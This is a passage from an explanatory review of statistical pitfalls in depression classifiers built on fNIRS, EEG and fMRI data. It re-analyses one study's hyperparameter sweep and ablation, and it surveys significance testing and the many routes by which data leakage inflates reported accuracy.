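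But a plateau is weak evidence that 80 percent is the right level. All ten scores come from the same people, and if those people happen to be easy to classify, the whole curve moves up. In the example with 50 people and a correlation of 0.8, this shared error has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, and no sweep can detect it. A very flat curve is a sign that the ten networks label almost everyone the same way, so they amount to a single test. Anything else the networks have in common, such as an architecture chosen for its score on the same people, also raises the whole plateau.

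The argument is strongest when the researchers fixed everything else before the sweep, covered a wide range of values and published all the scores. It also helps to test a version without the component that k controls, because if that version's score is on the plateau too, the component contributes nothing. A plateau that reappears in a new group of people is much better evidence, because luck specific to the first group doesn't carry over.

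If ten values of k are equally good, the gap between the best and worst accuracy should still be nearly ten points when the test set has 50 people and the correlation between the settings' results is 0.8. A peak at k = 7 that stands five points above its neighbours on a jagged curve is therefore what noise alone would produce, so there is no need to explain why seven would be the right number for depression.

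## A sweep over k and an ablation table, worked through

Yang and colleagues, whose fNIRS recordings were the earlier example of how a depression classifier works, published a sweep over ten values of k and an ablation of one component. Their study is large for this field, with 351 patients and 735 healthy controls tested at one hospital. They reported every score in the sweep, so a reader can work out how much of the result chance could explain.

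The researchers split each signal by frequency with a Fourier transform and keep the k strongest waves. They chose k = 8, for which they report an accuracy of 86.4 percent and an F1 of 83.3 percent.

### The protocol

The researchers divided the participants into four folds with the same proportion of patients in each. They fixed the random seed at 2024 so that every model used the same folds, which makes comparisons fairer but means the results come from only one random split. For each fold, they trained the network and picked the epoch with the highest F1, then averaged the scores over the four folds. They mention training and validation data but describe no separate test set, so they seem to have used the same 270 or so people in each fold both to choose the epoch and to score the network.

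This bias grows with the number of epochs, and training probably ran for about 100, since the last planned cut in the learning rate comes at epoch 90. Suppose all 100 are equally accurate on average and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The best epoch in each fold would then look about 1.7 points more accurate than it is, and averaging over four folds would not remove the excess. With a correlation of 0.8 the excess would be 2.4 points, and with 0.95 it would be 1.2. The support vector machine in the same comparison has no epochs to choose from, so its accuracy is not inflated in this way.

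The calculations below assume that each person served as a test case exactly once. The researchers report using a "stratified shuffle split", which is also the name of a scikit-learn routine that draws each test group independently. If they used that routine, about a third of the participants were never tested, others were tested several times, and the true standard errors are about 30 percent larger than those given here.

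### One network on 96 and on 1,086 people

Yang and colleagues also retrained the graph network from *GNN-Based Depression Recognition Using Spatio-Temporal Information* (Yu and colleagues, 2022), once on a random subset of 96 people with the same mix of patients and controls as in previous work, and once on everyone.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result, 96 people | 85.4% | 70.0% | 48.8% | 56.3% |
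| Retrained on 96 people | 83.3% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| Retrained on 1,086 people | 80.75% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

Accuracy fell and F1 rose on the full sample, which the researchers rightly take as a reason to report more than accuracy. The scores for the 96-person sample are consistent with about 20 patients, of whom the network identified 12, and eight false positives. Labeling everyone healthy would have been right for 79.2 percent of that sample but only 67.7 percent of the full sample. The network therefore did better than labeling everyone healthy by four percentage points on the small sample and 13 on the full sample.

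The rise in F1 is weaker evidence that the network improved with more data. Patients make up a larger share of the full sample, and that alone raises F1. If only 20.8 percent of the full sample had been patients, a network with the same recall and specificity would have had an F1 of about 63 percent, so the larger share of patients explains roughly half of the 15-point gain. The rest could be due to chance, because an F1 calculated from 12 patients found, eight missed and eight false alarms has a 95 percent interval of about 42 to 76 percent.

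Their table also lists three other networks for the 96-person setting, with accuracies of 76.2, 71.4 and 66.7 percent. These match 16, 15 and 14 correct answers out of 21, and all the other scores for the three networks fit a test group of 21 people that included four patients. One network found two of the four patients, and the other two found none. These rows may come from a single held-out group, which the researchers criticise an earlier study for relying on.

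### The sweep from k = 1 to k = 10

| k | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 85.0% | 80.4% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 83.4% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 82.3% |
| 6 | 84.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| 7 | 85.6% | 80.7% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| 8 | 86.4% | 83.8% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
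| 9 | 85.4% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.2% |

According to the graph's caption, performance improves as k goes from 1 to 8 and then declines. All four scores fall from k = 8 to k = 10, but the table shows no steady rise before that. F1 is the same at k = 7 as at k = 1, and accuracy is as high at k = 2 as at k = 8. Straight lines fitted to the scores for k = 1 to 8 rise by 0.04 points per step for accuracy and 0.17 for F1. The correlations with k are 0.13 and 0.36, below the value of about 0.71 needed for significance with eight data points.

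Suppose all ten settings are equally good, errors on different people are independent, and the scores are roughly normally distributed. The ten accuracies average 85.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With 1,086 test people, each accuracy has a standard error of 1.1 points, which is larger than the standard deviation across the whole sweep.

The F1 scores average 81.6 percent with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, and the best one is 1.7 standard deviations above the average. If the ten scores differed only by chance, we would expect the best to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or 1.6 when the standard deviation is calculated from the same ten values. To count as an outlier in a standard test, it would have to be about 2.2 above. The best accuracy is 1.1 standard deviations above its average, which is less than chance alone would usually produce.

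Choosing k = 8 therefore inflated the result only a little. If the researchers had reported the average over the ten settings, accuracy would have been 0.9 points lower and F1 1.8 points lower. But the sweep is not evidence that eight waves work better for depression than two.

There is also a physical reason to doubt that k = 8 is special. The researchers filtered the signals to keep only frequencies between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz. A Fourier transform of a 60-second period can separate frequencies a sixtieth of a hertz apart, so only about six fit into that band, and only about three fit for the 30-second period. A seventh or eighth wave would mostly add residue from the filter and from the abrupt ends of each period, so one would expect a flat curve.

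The row for k = 3 suggests how much the folds can differ. Its F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall. This cannot happen within a single fold, and it can happen in an average over folds only if precision and recall differed greatly within them, here by about 30 points in a typical fold. With a gap that large, the network was labelling too many people depressed in some folds and too few in others.

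### Scores that do not fit together

Yang and colleagues call their precision, recall and F1 "micro" scores, but micro scores would all equal the accuracy, and these do not. The table mixes two methods, since the scores of the three networks tested on 21 people match macro averages, while those of the earlier graph network match scores for the depression class alone.

The headline scores are also hard to reconcile. If the precision of 83.8 percent and the recall of 83.2 percent describe the depressed class, the network found 292 of the 351 patients, missed 59 and produced about 56 false positives. That makes about 115 errors among 1,086 people, an accuracy of 89.4 percent, but the reported accuracy of 86.4 percent means 148 errors. The same calculation comes within one point of the reported accuracy for the ten versions of conventional classifiers in the comparison, but it is also off by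 about three points for the earlier graph network. That network has two sets of scores on the same people, with an F1 of 70.5 percent in one table and 75.5 percent in another.

Macro averaging would fit the headline figures better, but it cannot explain the results on a second, balanced sample, described below. Macro recall equals accuracy when the two groups are the same size, and in that sample they differ. Averaging precision over folds could also cause a gap, but if recall was similar in every fold, about nine-tenths of the false alarms would have to come from a single fold.

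Under either explanation, the network's F1 is lower when measured on the same basis as the other classifiers' scores. If the reported scores are macro averages, its F1 for depression is about 78 percent. If the accuracy and recall are right and averaging distorted the precision, it is about 80 percent. The best conventional classifier, a support vector machine, had an F1 of 74.9 percent, so the network's lead would shrink from eight points to between three and five. A confusion matrix for each model would show which explanation is correct.

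### The ablation of the attention module

The researchers added a module that multiplies each wave by a weight, so the network can emphasize some frequencies over others. The starting weights come from the correlation between each wave's amplitude and the diagnosis. The researchers calculated these correlations on the training participants only and warned that using all participants would leak information. For the ablation, they removed the module at three values of k.

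| k | Module | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Without | 83.9% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 78.2% |
| 2 | With | 86.4% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| 5 | Without | 83.2% | 74.7% | 80.6% | 77.4% |
| 5 | With | 86.3% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 82.3% |
| 8 | Without | 84.3% | 77.4% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| 8 | With | 86.4% | 83.8% | 83.2% | 83.3% |

With the module, accuracy rises by 2.5, 3.1 and 2.1 points, so 23 to 34 more people are classified correctly. At k = 2, however, recall falls by 3.8 points, so the network misses about 13 more patients. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the module improves the scores whatever the value of k.

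The gain in accuracy is still the best-supported result in their comparisons. All ten networks with the module were more accurate than any of the three without it. If the module did nothing and the 13 runs were interchangeable, the chance of all ten ranking above the other three would be one in 286.

The size of the gain is less certain. Three of the four highest accuracies in the sweep happen to be at k = 2, 5 and 8, so the table compares peak results with the module to ordinary results without it. The average gain at these three values is 2.6 points, but it falls to about 1.8 if the with-module average is taken over all ten settings.

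### Testing whether a gain is real

Two versions of a classifier that label the same people can be compared with McNemar's test. It ignores everyone whom both versions get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number of people whom only the new version classifies correctly, and c the number whom only the old version does. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. At k = 8, b − c is about 23. The gain is then significant only if the two versions disagree on fewer than about 135 people, and the published averages do not contain that number.

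If all values of k are equally good, the sweep's standard deviation of 0.8 points in accuracy means that any two settings label about 13 percent of people, or 138, differently. If removing the module changes about as many labels, the statistic is about 3.8 at k = 8, almost exactly at the threshold. It is 5.3 at k = 2 and 8.2 at k = 5, both above the threshold. These figures are rough estimates, and the researchers could calculate the statistic exactly from the predictions for each person.

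Many papers instead compare the two versions' scores fold by fold with a paired t-test. This test treats the overlapping folds as independent experiments, the mistake described earlier, so it understates the uncertainty.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often a paired t-test on cross-validation scores gives a false positive. They took data on handwritten digits, brain scans, forests and metabolic pathways, made two copies of each sample, and randomly shuffled the same share of labels in each copy. The same algorithm should do equally well on average when trained on either copy, so a sound test should find a difference no more than 5 percent of the time. The paired t-test found one about 19 percent of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation. This rose to 77 percent with 30 rounds, because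 every extra round adds scores from the same data, which the test treats as new evidence.

Zeng and colleagues also reviewed 1,875 model-comparison studies from high-impact journals. In 54 percent, it was unclear whether the researchers had run any test or reported a confidence interval for the comparison. Of the 210 studies with a test on fold scores that they could evaluate, 204 used one that ignores the dependence between folds. Some researchers acknowledge the problem. For example, *Contrastive and Transfer Learning for Aligned Multimodal Neuroimaging Classification*, a study of autism, describes its own paired t-tests on five folds as exploratory.

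The correction applied earlier to ten-fold cross-validation is the corrected resampled t-test from *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 2003). With four folds, it more than doubles the estimated variance of the mean gain by adding the ratio of test people to training people (1/3) to the usual factor of 1/4. A gain of 2.1 points would be significant only if the gains in the four folds had a standard deviation below 0.9 points. If the two versions disagree on 13 percent of people, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

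Repeating the cross-validation with ten seeds would raise the permitted standard deviation only to 1.7 points, because the ratio of test to training participants doesn't change with the number of seeds. So even with 1,086 people, a proper test could easily miss a real improvement of two points. Repeating with new seeds is still useful because it shows whether the gain depends on one lucky split of the participants or one set of starting weights.

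The correction assumes a fixed correlation between folds, and that assumption can be wrong. In one of the two kinds of simulation that Zeng and colleagues ran, the corrected test reported too many false differences in 44 percent of scenarios with ten folds and in 19 percent with five. They propose a test called SHARP, which splits the sample into random halves and cross-validates separately within each half. Because the halves have no people in common, comparing their results over many random splits makes it possible to estimate the correlation, which ordinary cross-validation does not allow. But each network is trained on less than half of the people, and for small samples they recommend the corrected t-test as a reasonable alternative.

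In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* (2025), Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues trained one classifier and made two variants of it, one by adding a set of random numbers to its weights and the other by subtracting the same numbers. They compared the variants on three collections of brain scans. In the largest collection, repeating cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of "significant" differences by 49 percentage points on average. A random change can make one variant truly better for a given task, so these are not exact false-positive rates. But a test's conclusion about the same pair should not depend on how many times cross-validation is repeated.

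They advise researchers with only one dataset to use McNemar's test, or a similar test for the AUC (DeLong's), because the number of folds affects these tests less. Zeng and colleagues found that DeLong's test on predictions pooled over ten folds still gave false positives 21 percent of the time. McNemar's test is valid for comparing two trained networks on people whose data were not used to develop either one. On pooled folds it probably finds significance too often, so a gain that fails the test can be ignored, but a gain that passes still needs the other checks.

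*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* found that new classification methods had a median lead of one percentage point of accuracy over the second best, with a median test set of 500 images. Only 13 percent of the classification papers used a significance test. In 86 percent of all the classification papers, the probability that the new method was no better than the second best exceeded 5 percent, and in 58 percent it exceeded 30 percent. Showing a one-point lead convincingly would take at least eight times as many test images, or about 4,000.

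### Baselines that get less tuning

Yang and colleagues compared their graph network with five conventional classifiers, each trained on two types of features. The best two, a support vector machine and a method based on decision trees (XGBoost), reached 83.8 and 83.9 percent accuracy. Without its attention module, the graph network did about as well, at 83.2 to 84.3 percent. The full network's lead over the conventional classifiers therefore depends entirely on the module, and it is 2.5 points at k = 8 and 1.7 points on average over the sweep. Choosing the best epoch using the test participants might add about as much.

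The researchers also tried ten values of k for the network, but they describe no search over settings for the conventional classifiers, whose results can depend heavily on one or two such choices. An equal comparison would use a similar number of trials for every method and choose its settings using only the training data.

*fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) compared ten methods on near-infrared recordings from 375 participants, across 23 classification tasks such as telling mental arithmetic from rest. It tuned the methods by nested cross-validation, repeated five times. On people outside the training data, the best network averaged 57.8 percent accuracy and linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear method, averaged 56.8 percent, a difference that was not significant. Several more complex networks did worse than the linear method, and one of them, despite strong results in its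 original study, came last with 52.4 percent. In an earlier review of deep learning on such recordings, 26 of 32 studies had reported that their network beat conventional methods.

None of the 23 tasks involves depression and none of the ten methods is a graph network, so the benchmark does not test the design by Yang and colleagues. The participants were mostly young adults, and each dataset had between five and 68 people. Deep networks may gain more from a thousand participants. But the contrast with the 26 studies suggests that many of the reported improvements came from how researchers ran the comparison.

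Unequal tuning may have an even larger effect in small studies. Screven, Necz and colleagues (2022), in *Using Graph Convolutional Networks to Address fMRI Small Data Problems*, predicted which of 82 people with early psychosis would improve with treatment. Their graph network reached 72.2 percent accuracy and an ordinary network given the same data reached 60.1 percent. Predicting that everyone would improve would have been 57.3 percent accurate. They trained the graph network with a learning rate of 0.1 and the ordinary one with 0.001, and they describe no search for the best rate for either.

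They report the difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), with margins of less than one point around each accuracy. Those margins seem to describe the variation between repeated runs on the same 82 people. The standard error for a new group of 82 people would be about five points. The difference amounts to about ten people, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two networks gave different predictions for no more than about 25 people.

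### What sex predicts, and the matched subset

In the full sample, 69 percent of the patients but only 34 percent of the controls were female. A rule that calls every female participant depressed and every male participant healthy would be right for 730 of the 1,086 people, or 67.2 percent. That is slightly less accurate than calling everyone healthy, but the rule has a balanced accuracy of 67.7 percent and an F1 of 57.6 percent without using any brain recordings. The patients were also older, averaging 15.2 years against 12.8, so adding age to the rule would probably improve it. If sex or age affects the recordings, a network can pick up part of this difference and score well without detecting depression.

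Yang and colleagues addressed the problem with propensity score matching, which pairs patients with controls who have similar characteristics. This left 210 patients and 210 controls, but they give no table of age and sex for the matched groups. The network reached 83.1 percent accuracy with an F1 of 83.3 percent, and the support vector machine reached 80.7 percent accuracy. The network's accuracy was lower than in the full sample, but it was 33 points above the trivial rule's 50 percent, compared with a margin of 19 points in the full sample. The matched result is therefore better evidence that the recordings contain information about the diagnosis.

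The network's accuracy of 83.1 percent on 420 people has a 95 percent confidence interval of 79 to 86 percent. Each fold contains only 105 people, so choosing the best of 100 epochs could add about three points under the same assumptions as before. If it did, the network's accuracy without that gain would be about 80 percent, level with the support vector machine. The researchers report an AUC of 0.868 for the network and describe it as only 0.3 percent higher than the baselines, so the two kinds of classifier rank people almost equally well.

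Their data therefore support an accuracy of roughly 80 percent for telling young patients from healthy controls at this one hospital, if the matching worked. The attention module may add one or two percentage points to the accuracy. The results do not establish that eight waves are the right number or that a graph network beats a well-tuned support vector machine, and the model was not tested at another hospital. The researchers could settle the first two questions without recruiting anyone, by rerunning the comparison with an inner validation loop to choose k and the epoch and publishing each person's predicted label.

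## How information about the test people reaches the model

Olbrich and colleagues partly blame leakage for the very high accuracies in EEG research. Leakage can change an accuracy by less than one percentage point or by more than forty, depending mainly on whether the test people's diagnoses, or near-copies of their recordings, get into the training data.

### Pieces of one person on both sides of the split

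Researchers often cut a recording into short segments, or a scan into slices, to get more training examples. It is a mistake to then split these pieces at random between the training and test data, because most people will have pieces in both. A person's pieces all carry the same diagnosis, and they resemble one another because they share a skull and an electrode placement or scanner. A network can learn to recognise the person and recall the diagnosis without learning anything about the illness.

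Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, measured this effect on DEAP, a public collection of EEG from 32 volunteers who each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated their feelings. They trained a simple classifier separately for each volunteer to predict whether a video had felt pleasant. All segments of a video share its rating, so here they must all stay on the same side of the split. With uncut recordings, accuracy was about 53 percent. When they cut the recording for each video into six segments and assigned these to folds at random, accuracy passed 90 percent, and with 60 segments it came close to 100. When they kept each video's segments together, accuracy stayed around 52 percent however finely they cut the recordings.

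The researchers also put an EEG cap on a watermelon, took 40 one-minute segments of the signal and labelled them at random. Randomly assigning segments to the training and test sets raised accuracy in much the same way, although the labels had no relation to the signal.

The same happens when the task is to diagnose a disease. In *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, Rahman (2026) cut fMRI scans from 20 controls and 20 people with prodromal Parkinson's disease, the stage before movement problems appear, into several thousand flat images, or slices. Rahman trained the same networks once with slices assigned at random and once with each person's slices kept together. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes an earlier comparison of this kind on MRI slices. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026)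 made a similar comparison on 3,064 slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour.

| Task | Slices split at random | Patients kept apart | Share of errors that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prodromal Parkinson's disease | about 99% or more | 58–67% | 97% or more |
| Alzheimer's disease | 94% | 66% | 82% |
| Type of brain tumour (balanced accuracy) | 97–98% | 92–95% | 56–70% |

The tumour classifiers gained only three to five points because they were already more than 90% accurate on new patients, since a tumour is visible in a single slice. Even so, a large share of their errors disappeared in all three cases. Scans contain only a weak signal for depression, so leakage can inflate a depression classifier's accuracy by far more points.

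Rahman's person-level figures are imprecise because each test group had only four people. Over repeated splits, the best network scored between the high 50s and 81 percent, averaging in the mid-60s. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but even the highest score was far below 99 percent.

EEG studies are at least as prone to this leakage, because one recording yields hundreds of segments. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* used recordings from 121 children, and its conventional classifiers lost more than 24 points when the data were split by child instead of by segment. A compact neural network still reached 72.7 percent on children who were not in its training data. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) asked whether high accuracies in EEG research on brain disorders come from recognising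 individuals. According to *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, they found that papers often leave it unclear whether the training and test sets contained different participants.

Splitting the data by person does not prevent false positives if the significance test then treats windows of data from the same person as independent. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies of 20 to 80 people, with 8 to 30 windows of sensor data each and no difference between the groups. Every analysis split the data by person. A test that treated the windows as independent still found an effect in 70 to 80 percent of the simulations, instead of the correct 5 percent, and adding people did not lower the rate. A permutation test that shuffled the diagnoses between people found an effect in 2.5 to 10 percent.

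Alve then applied the permutation test to a public set of wrist-movement recordings from 23 patients with depression and 32 controls. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.928 when scored per person (p = 0.005). Five of the patients were in hospital, where the ward routine could affect how much they moved, but excluding them barely changed the AUC. A classifier can therefore still score high on a small sample when the data are split properly. However, the patients had fewer days of recording than the controls, and matching the groups on this lowered the AUC to 0.890.

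### An EEG model with 97.5 percent accuracy

Hazra and Ghosh (2025), in *Bridging Accuracy and Explainability in EEG-based Graph Attention Network for Depression Detection*, report one of the highest recent accuracy figures for depression. Their graph network, ExPANet, treats 19 electrodes as nodes and measures how synchronized their signals are. From a public Malaysian collection of 34 patients and 30 controls, they chose 28 of each based on recording length and quality. They cut the recordings into 6,440 five-second segments, each overlapping the next by half. The network reached 97.5 percent accuracy in what they call a "subject-specific" ten-fold test.

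In EEG research, that term usually describes a model trained and tested on the same person. It cannot mean that here, because each participant has only one diagnosis, so a model of one person would have no classes to tell apart. Each person's segments were either spread over the ten folds or kept in one fold. Hazra and Ghosh do not say which, and they report no separate result on unseen people for this collection.

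If the researchers split the segments randomly between training and test data, the overlap makes the leak worse than in the examples above. Each segment shares its first 2.5 seconds with the previous segment and its last 2.5 seconds with the next. Each neighbour has a 90 percent chance of being in the training data, so the network would already have trained on the entire signal in about 81 percent of the test segments.

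Hazra and Ghosh describe the variation between folds as small and take this as a sign that the network is dependable across people. Splitting the segments randomly would also produce small variation, since every fold would contain segments from the same 56 people. Folds of five or six different people would normally vary more, because one misclassified person could move a fold's score by nearly 20 points. The small variation therefore suggests a segment-level split but does not prove it.

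The figure may also be possible with a sound split. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues came within about two points of it when they split their data by person. Their EEG collection is apparently the same one, as it has the same numbers of patients and controls.

| | Hazra and Ghosh | Jiang, Cheng and colleagues | Olbrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 64 | 349 |
| Collections | 1 | 1 | 6 |
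| Each person on one side of the split | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy on segments | 97.5% | 95.3% | – |
| Accuracy on people | – | 96.7% | 67.5% |

The drop to 67.5 percent suggests that something about the Malaysian recordings makes the two groups unusually easy to separate, even when the segments are split correctly. A leak could explain some of the 97.5 percent, but removing it would not show that the network recognises depression in people from elsewhere. ExPANet reached 91.4 percent on a second dataset of 46 American students.

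### Choosing features with the test people's diagnoses

A scan can provide thousands of correlations between brain regions, so researchers often keep only those that differ most between patients and controls. If they select these using the whole sample before cross-validating, the test people's diagnoses influence which correlations the classifier receives.

Suppose that 30 "patients" and 30 "controls" each have 6,670 random, independent numbers in place of brain correlations. By chance, the ten numbers that differ most between the groups will differ by about 0.9 standard deviations on average. If all 60 people are used to choose those ten, a classifier that adds them up will be right for roughly 90 percent of people in cross-validation, although its accuracy on new people is 50 percent. Holding people out during cross-validation does not help, because their data were already used to choose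 the ten numbers. Real brain correlations are related to one another, which makes the effect smaller.

Khan and colleagues measured it on DEAP with a test set of 30 percent of each volunteer's videos. Choosing the features on all the videos instead of the training videos raised accuracy from 62.2 to 77.4 percent for pleasantness. Across the three kinds of rating, the gain was 14 to 18 points, and on the watermelon it was 17. (Tuning the classifier's settings on the test videos added even more, 21 to 27 points.)

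Selecting features on all the data, including the test cases, inflates scores much less when there are more cases or fewer features. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* compared leaky and correct versions of the same analyses on 2,047 tabular datasets. Among the 49 datasets with many features for their size, this mistake raised the AUC by an average of 1.8 points. In *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers*, it raised a score for predicting Alzheimer's disease from 0.737 to 0.773.

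Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, found that many psychiatric studies had cross-validated incorrectly or not at all. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, tested five kinds of leakage on maps of brain connections from four large datasets. An earlier version of their study, *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, reports that selecting features using all the data severely inflated the results, and that leakage had a larger effect when they cut the samples to sizes common in neuroimaging. It also describes a prominent article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. The predictions had no value once other researchers removed the feature-selection leak, and the journal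 has since retracted the article.

Of 37 DEAP papers that reduced the number of features, Khan and colleagues judged that 27 had done so using the whole dataset, including the test data, while only two had done it correctly and eight were unclear. Rosenblatt and colleagues, however, thought this mistake was probably rare in published work.

### Steps that ignore the diagnosis

Normalising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Textbooks warn against calculating these two numbers on the whole sample, because the test people then influence how the training data are scaled. The influence is usually tiny, because each person in a sample of 100 contributes only a hundredth of the average and the calculation does not use the diagnoses.

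*Which Leakage Types Matter?* tested this and eight related mistakes, including removing outliers and compressing the features on all the data. None of them raised the AUC by more than half a point, and several such steps in sequence lowered it by 0.7 points. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that using the whole sample to correct for differences between sites had little or no effect. An EEG or fMRI study that made only this kind of mistake would still report a roughly correct accuracy.

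The evidence is weaker for very small studies because the typical table had well over a thousand rows and only 18 features. The expected bias grows with the ratio of features to cases, so it could be larger for 60 people with thousands of features each. Any step that uses the diagnosis, such as setting the starting weights in Yang and colleagues' attention module, is a separate case, even if it looks like routine preparation.

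### Copies of the same person

Researchers with few patients and many controls sometimes balance the groups by repeating patients or creating artificial ones. SMOTE, a common method, blends the measurements of similar patients. Other researchers create extra examples by adding noise to recordings or flipping images. These methods are acceptable if researchers split the sample first and add the extra examples only to the training data. If they add the examples before splitting, copies of a test patient end up in the training data.

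In the earlier example of 20 patients and 76 controls, repeating the patients until the groups are equal produces almost four copies of each. If a program then splits all the records randomly into ten folds, a patient with four copies has only about a one in 1,000 chance of having them all in the same fold. The classifier will therefore have trained on an exact copy of nearly every patient it is tested on. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* cites a 2021 demonstration by Vandewiele and colleagues that applying SMOTE before splitting the data inflates the AUC.

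The closest measurement of the size of this effect comes from the paper's own experiment with duplicate rows, in which copies of test cases made up 5 to 30 percent of the data. The most extreme settings raised the AUC by more than seven points. The effect depended on how well an algorithm can memorise single cases. With 10 percent duplicates, the average gain was 0.37 times its standard deviation across datasets for naive Bayes, a very simple method, and 1.11 times for decision trees. The experiment did not include deep networks, but they can also memorise single cases, so their gain would probably be near the upper end.

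A dataset can also contain duplicates when researchers receive it. REST-meta-MDD, a Chinese collection of resting-state fMRI from 25 centres, contains 2,428 people (1,300 patients and 1,128 controls). The original quality rules reduce this to 1,642 people from 17 sites. In *Neurocircuitry-Inspired Hierarchical Graph Causal Attention Networks for Explainable Depression Identification*, Chen, Yang and Wang (2025) then removed Site 4 because its data duplicate those of Site 14. This excluded 18 patients and 23 controls, leaving 1,601 people from 16 sites.

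If all 41 duplicated people appear twice, 82 of the 1,642 records have a duplicate. In five-fold cross-validation, when one of these records is tested, its duplicate has about an 80 percent chance of being in the training data, so a network could classify about 66 test records correctly by memorizing their duplicates. If it would otherwise have classified 65 percent of them correctly, overall accuracy would rise by about 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy 0.8 points above the best earlier result in their comparison, so even this modest error could change a ranking.

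Duplicates leak more information in leave-one-site-out testing. Chen and colleagues report 73.3 percent accuracy with this method, and *Beyond Site Agreement* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.4 percent. If the duplicates were left in, a network tested on Site 4 would already have trained on everyone from that site, because they also appear in the data as Site 14.

Chen and colleagues list the samples of eleven earlier papers on this collection, none of which used all 2,428 people. The largest sample, for the BrainNPT network, had 2,027. One paper used the same 1,601 people in the same proportions, and several others had between 1,570 and 1,611. A total close to 1,600 suggests, but does not prove, that the researchers removed Site 4. The entry for BrainIB gives a total of 1,604, but its groups of 848 patients and 794 controls add up to 1,642, the number before the removal. Papers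 on this collection should therefore list their sites as well as their totals.

Exact copies are easy to find. Li and Oluwadare calculated a digital fingerprint from the pixels of each of their 3,064 tumour images and found no two alike. This check would miss copies with different processing or cropping.

### Graphs built from all participants

In the graph networks described so far, each graph represents one brain. Some researchers instead build a single graph in which every node is a person and links join people with similar scans, ages or sites. The test people are then in the graph during training, with their diagnoses hidden. If the links depend only on the scans, the leak is similar to that from normalising on the whole sample, because it includes the test people's measurements but not their diagnoses. The accuracy may still not hold in a clinic, which would have to add each new patient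 to the graph and perhaps retrain the network.

The leak is more serious if the links use information that stands in for the diagnosis, such as a symptom score. In autism research, for example, recent models that use brain connections alone reach AUCs between 0.70 and 0.80, while studies that add questionnaire answers report accuracies of 95 to 100 percent, according to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*.

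A model can also receive information about test people's diagnoses through group averages. Chen and colleagues' network combines each person's connections with the average connections of patients and of controls. They calculated both averages from the training people alone. If they had included the test people, each test person's scan would have been part of the average for the correct group.

None of the studies above isolates the effect of a graph over all participants, but a simple case shows how strong the leak through averages can be. Suppose that n patients and n controls each have P independent random numbers, and a classifier assigns each person to the group with the closer average. Each person's own numbers pull the correct average towards them, and the classifier's accuracy is approximately

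Φ(√(P / 2n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 numbers and 30 people per group, the classifier would be right 90 percent of the time on pure noise. With 800 people per group, it would be right 60 percent of the time.

### How flawed evaluations passed peer review

Reviewers often miss leakage. Khan and colleagues examined 101 journal papers on emotion recognition with the DEAP dataset, published between 2017 and 2023 and chosen largely by citation count. They looked for four mistakes: splitting segments at random, reducing features on the whole dataset, tuning on the whole dataset, and choosing a model by its test score. They found at least one in 88 papers (87 percent) and two or more in 46. The most common was splitting segments at random, which they found in 58 papers.

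Khan and colleagues worked almost entirely from the published text, since only eight papers linked to their code. They argue that reviewers could have found the same mistakes by reading the methods sections. Relying on the text also makes their count of mistakes less certain, because some researchers may have done the analysis correctly but described it badly. The papers tended to leave out earlier studies with higher accuracy. Of the 21 that compared their accuracy with earlier work, only four listed a higher result.

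Emotion recognition is a different task from diagnosing depression, but studies of the two use overlapping methods and make similar mistakes. The review of Alzheimer's research cited above found that only two of 44 deep-learning studies met all three of its criteria for credible results.

Combining many studies does not remove the problem. *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* (van de Mortel and van Wingen, 2025) raises this concern about a meta-analysis of how well MRI and clinical information predict whether treatment for depression will work. The meta-analysis found MRI more accurate, with a log diagnostic odds ratio of 2.53 against 1.62 for clinical information. If recall and specificity are equal, these correspond to accuracies of about 78 and 69 percent. Leakage in the MRI studies could produce this advantage even if the scans were no better than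 the clinical information.

### When a within-person split is legitimate

Training and testing on the same person is correct when the finished system will be used that way. A headset that recognises its wearer's mood could start with a calibration session, and would then need to work well only on later recordings from the same wearer. Khan and colleagues tested this fairly by holding out whole videos.

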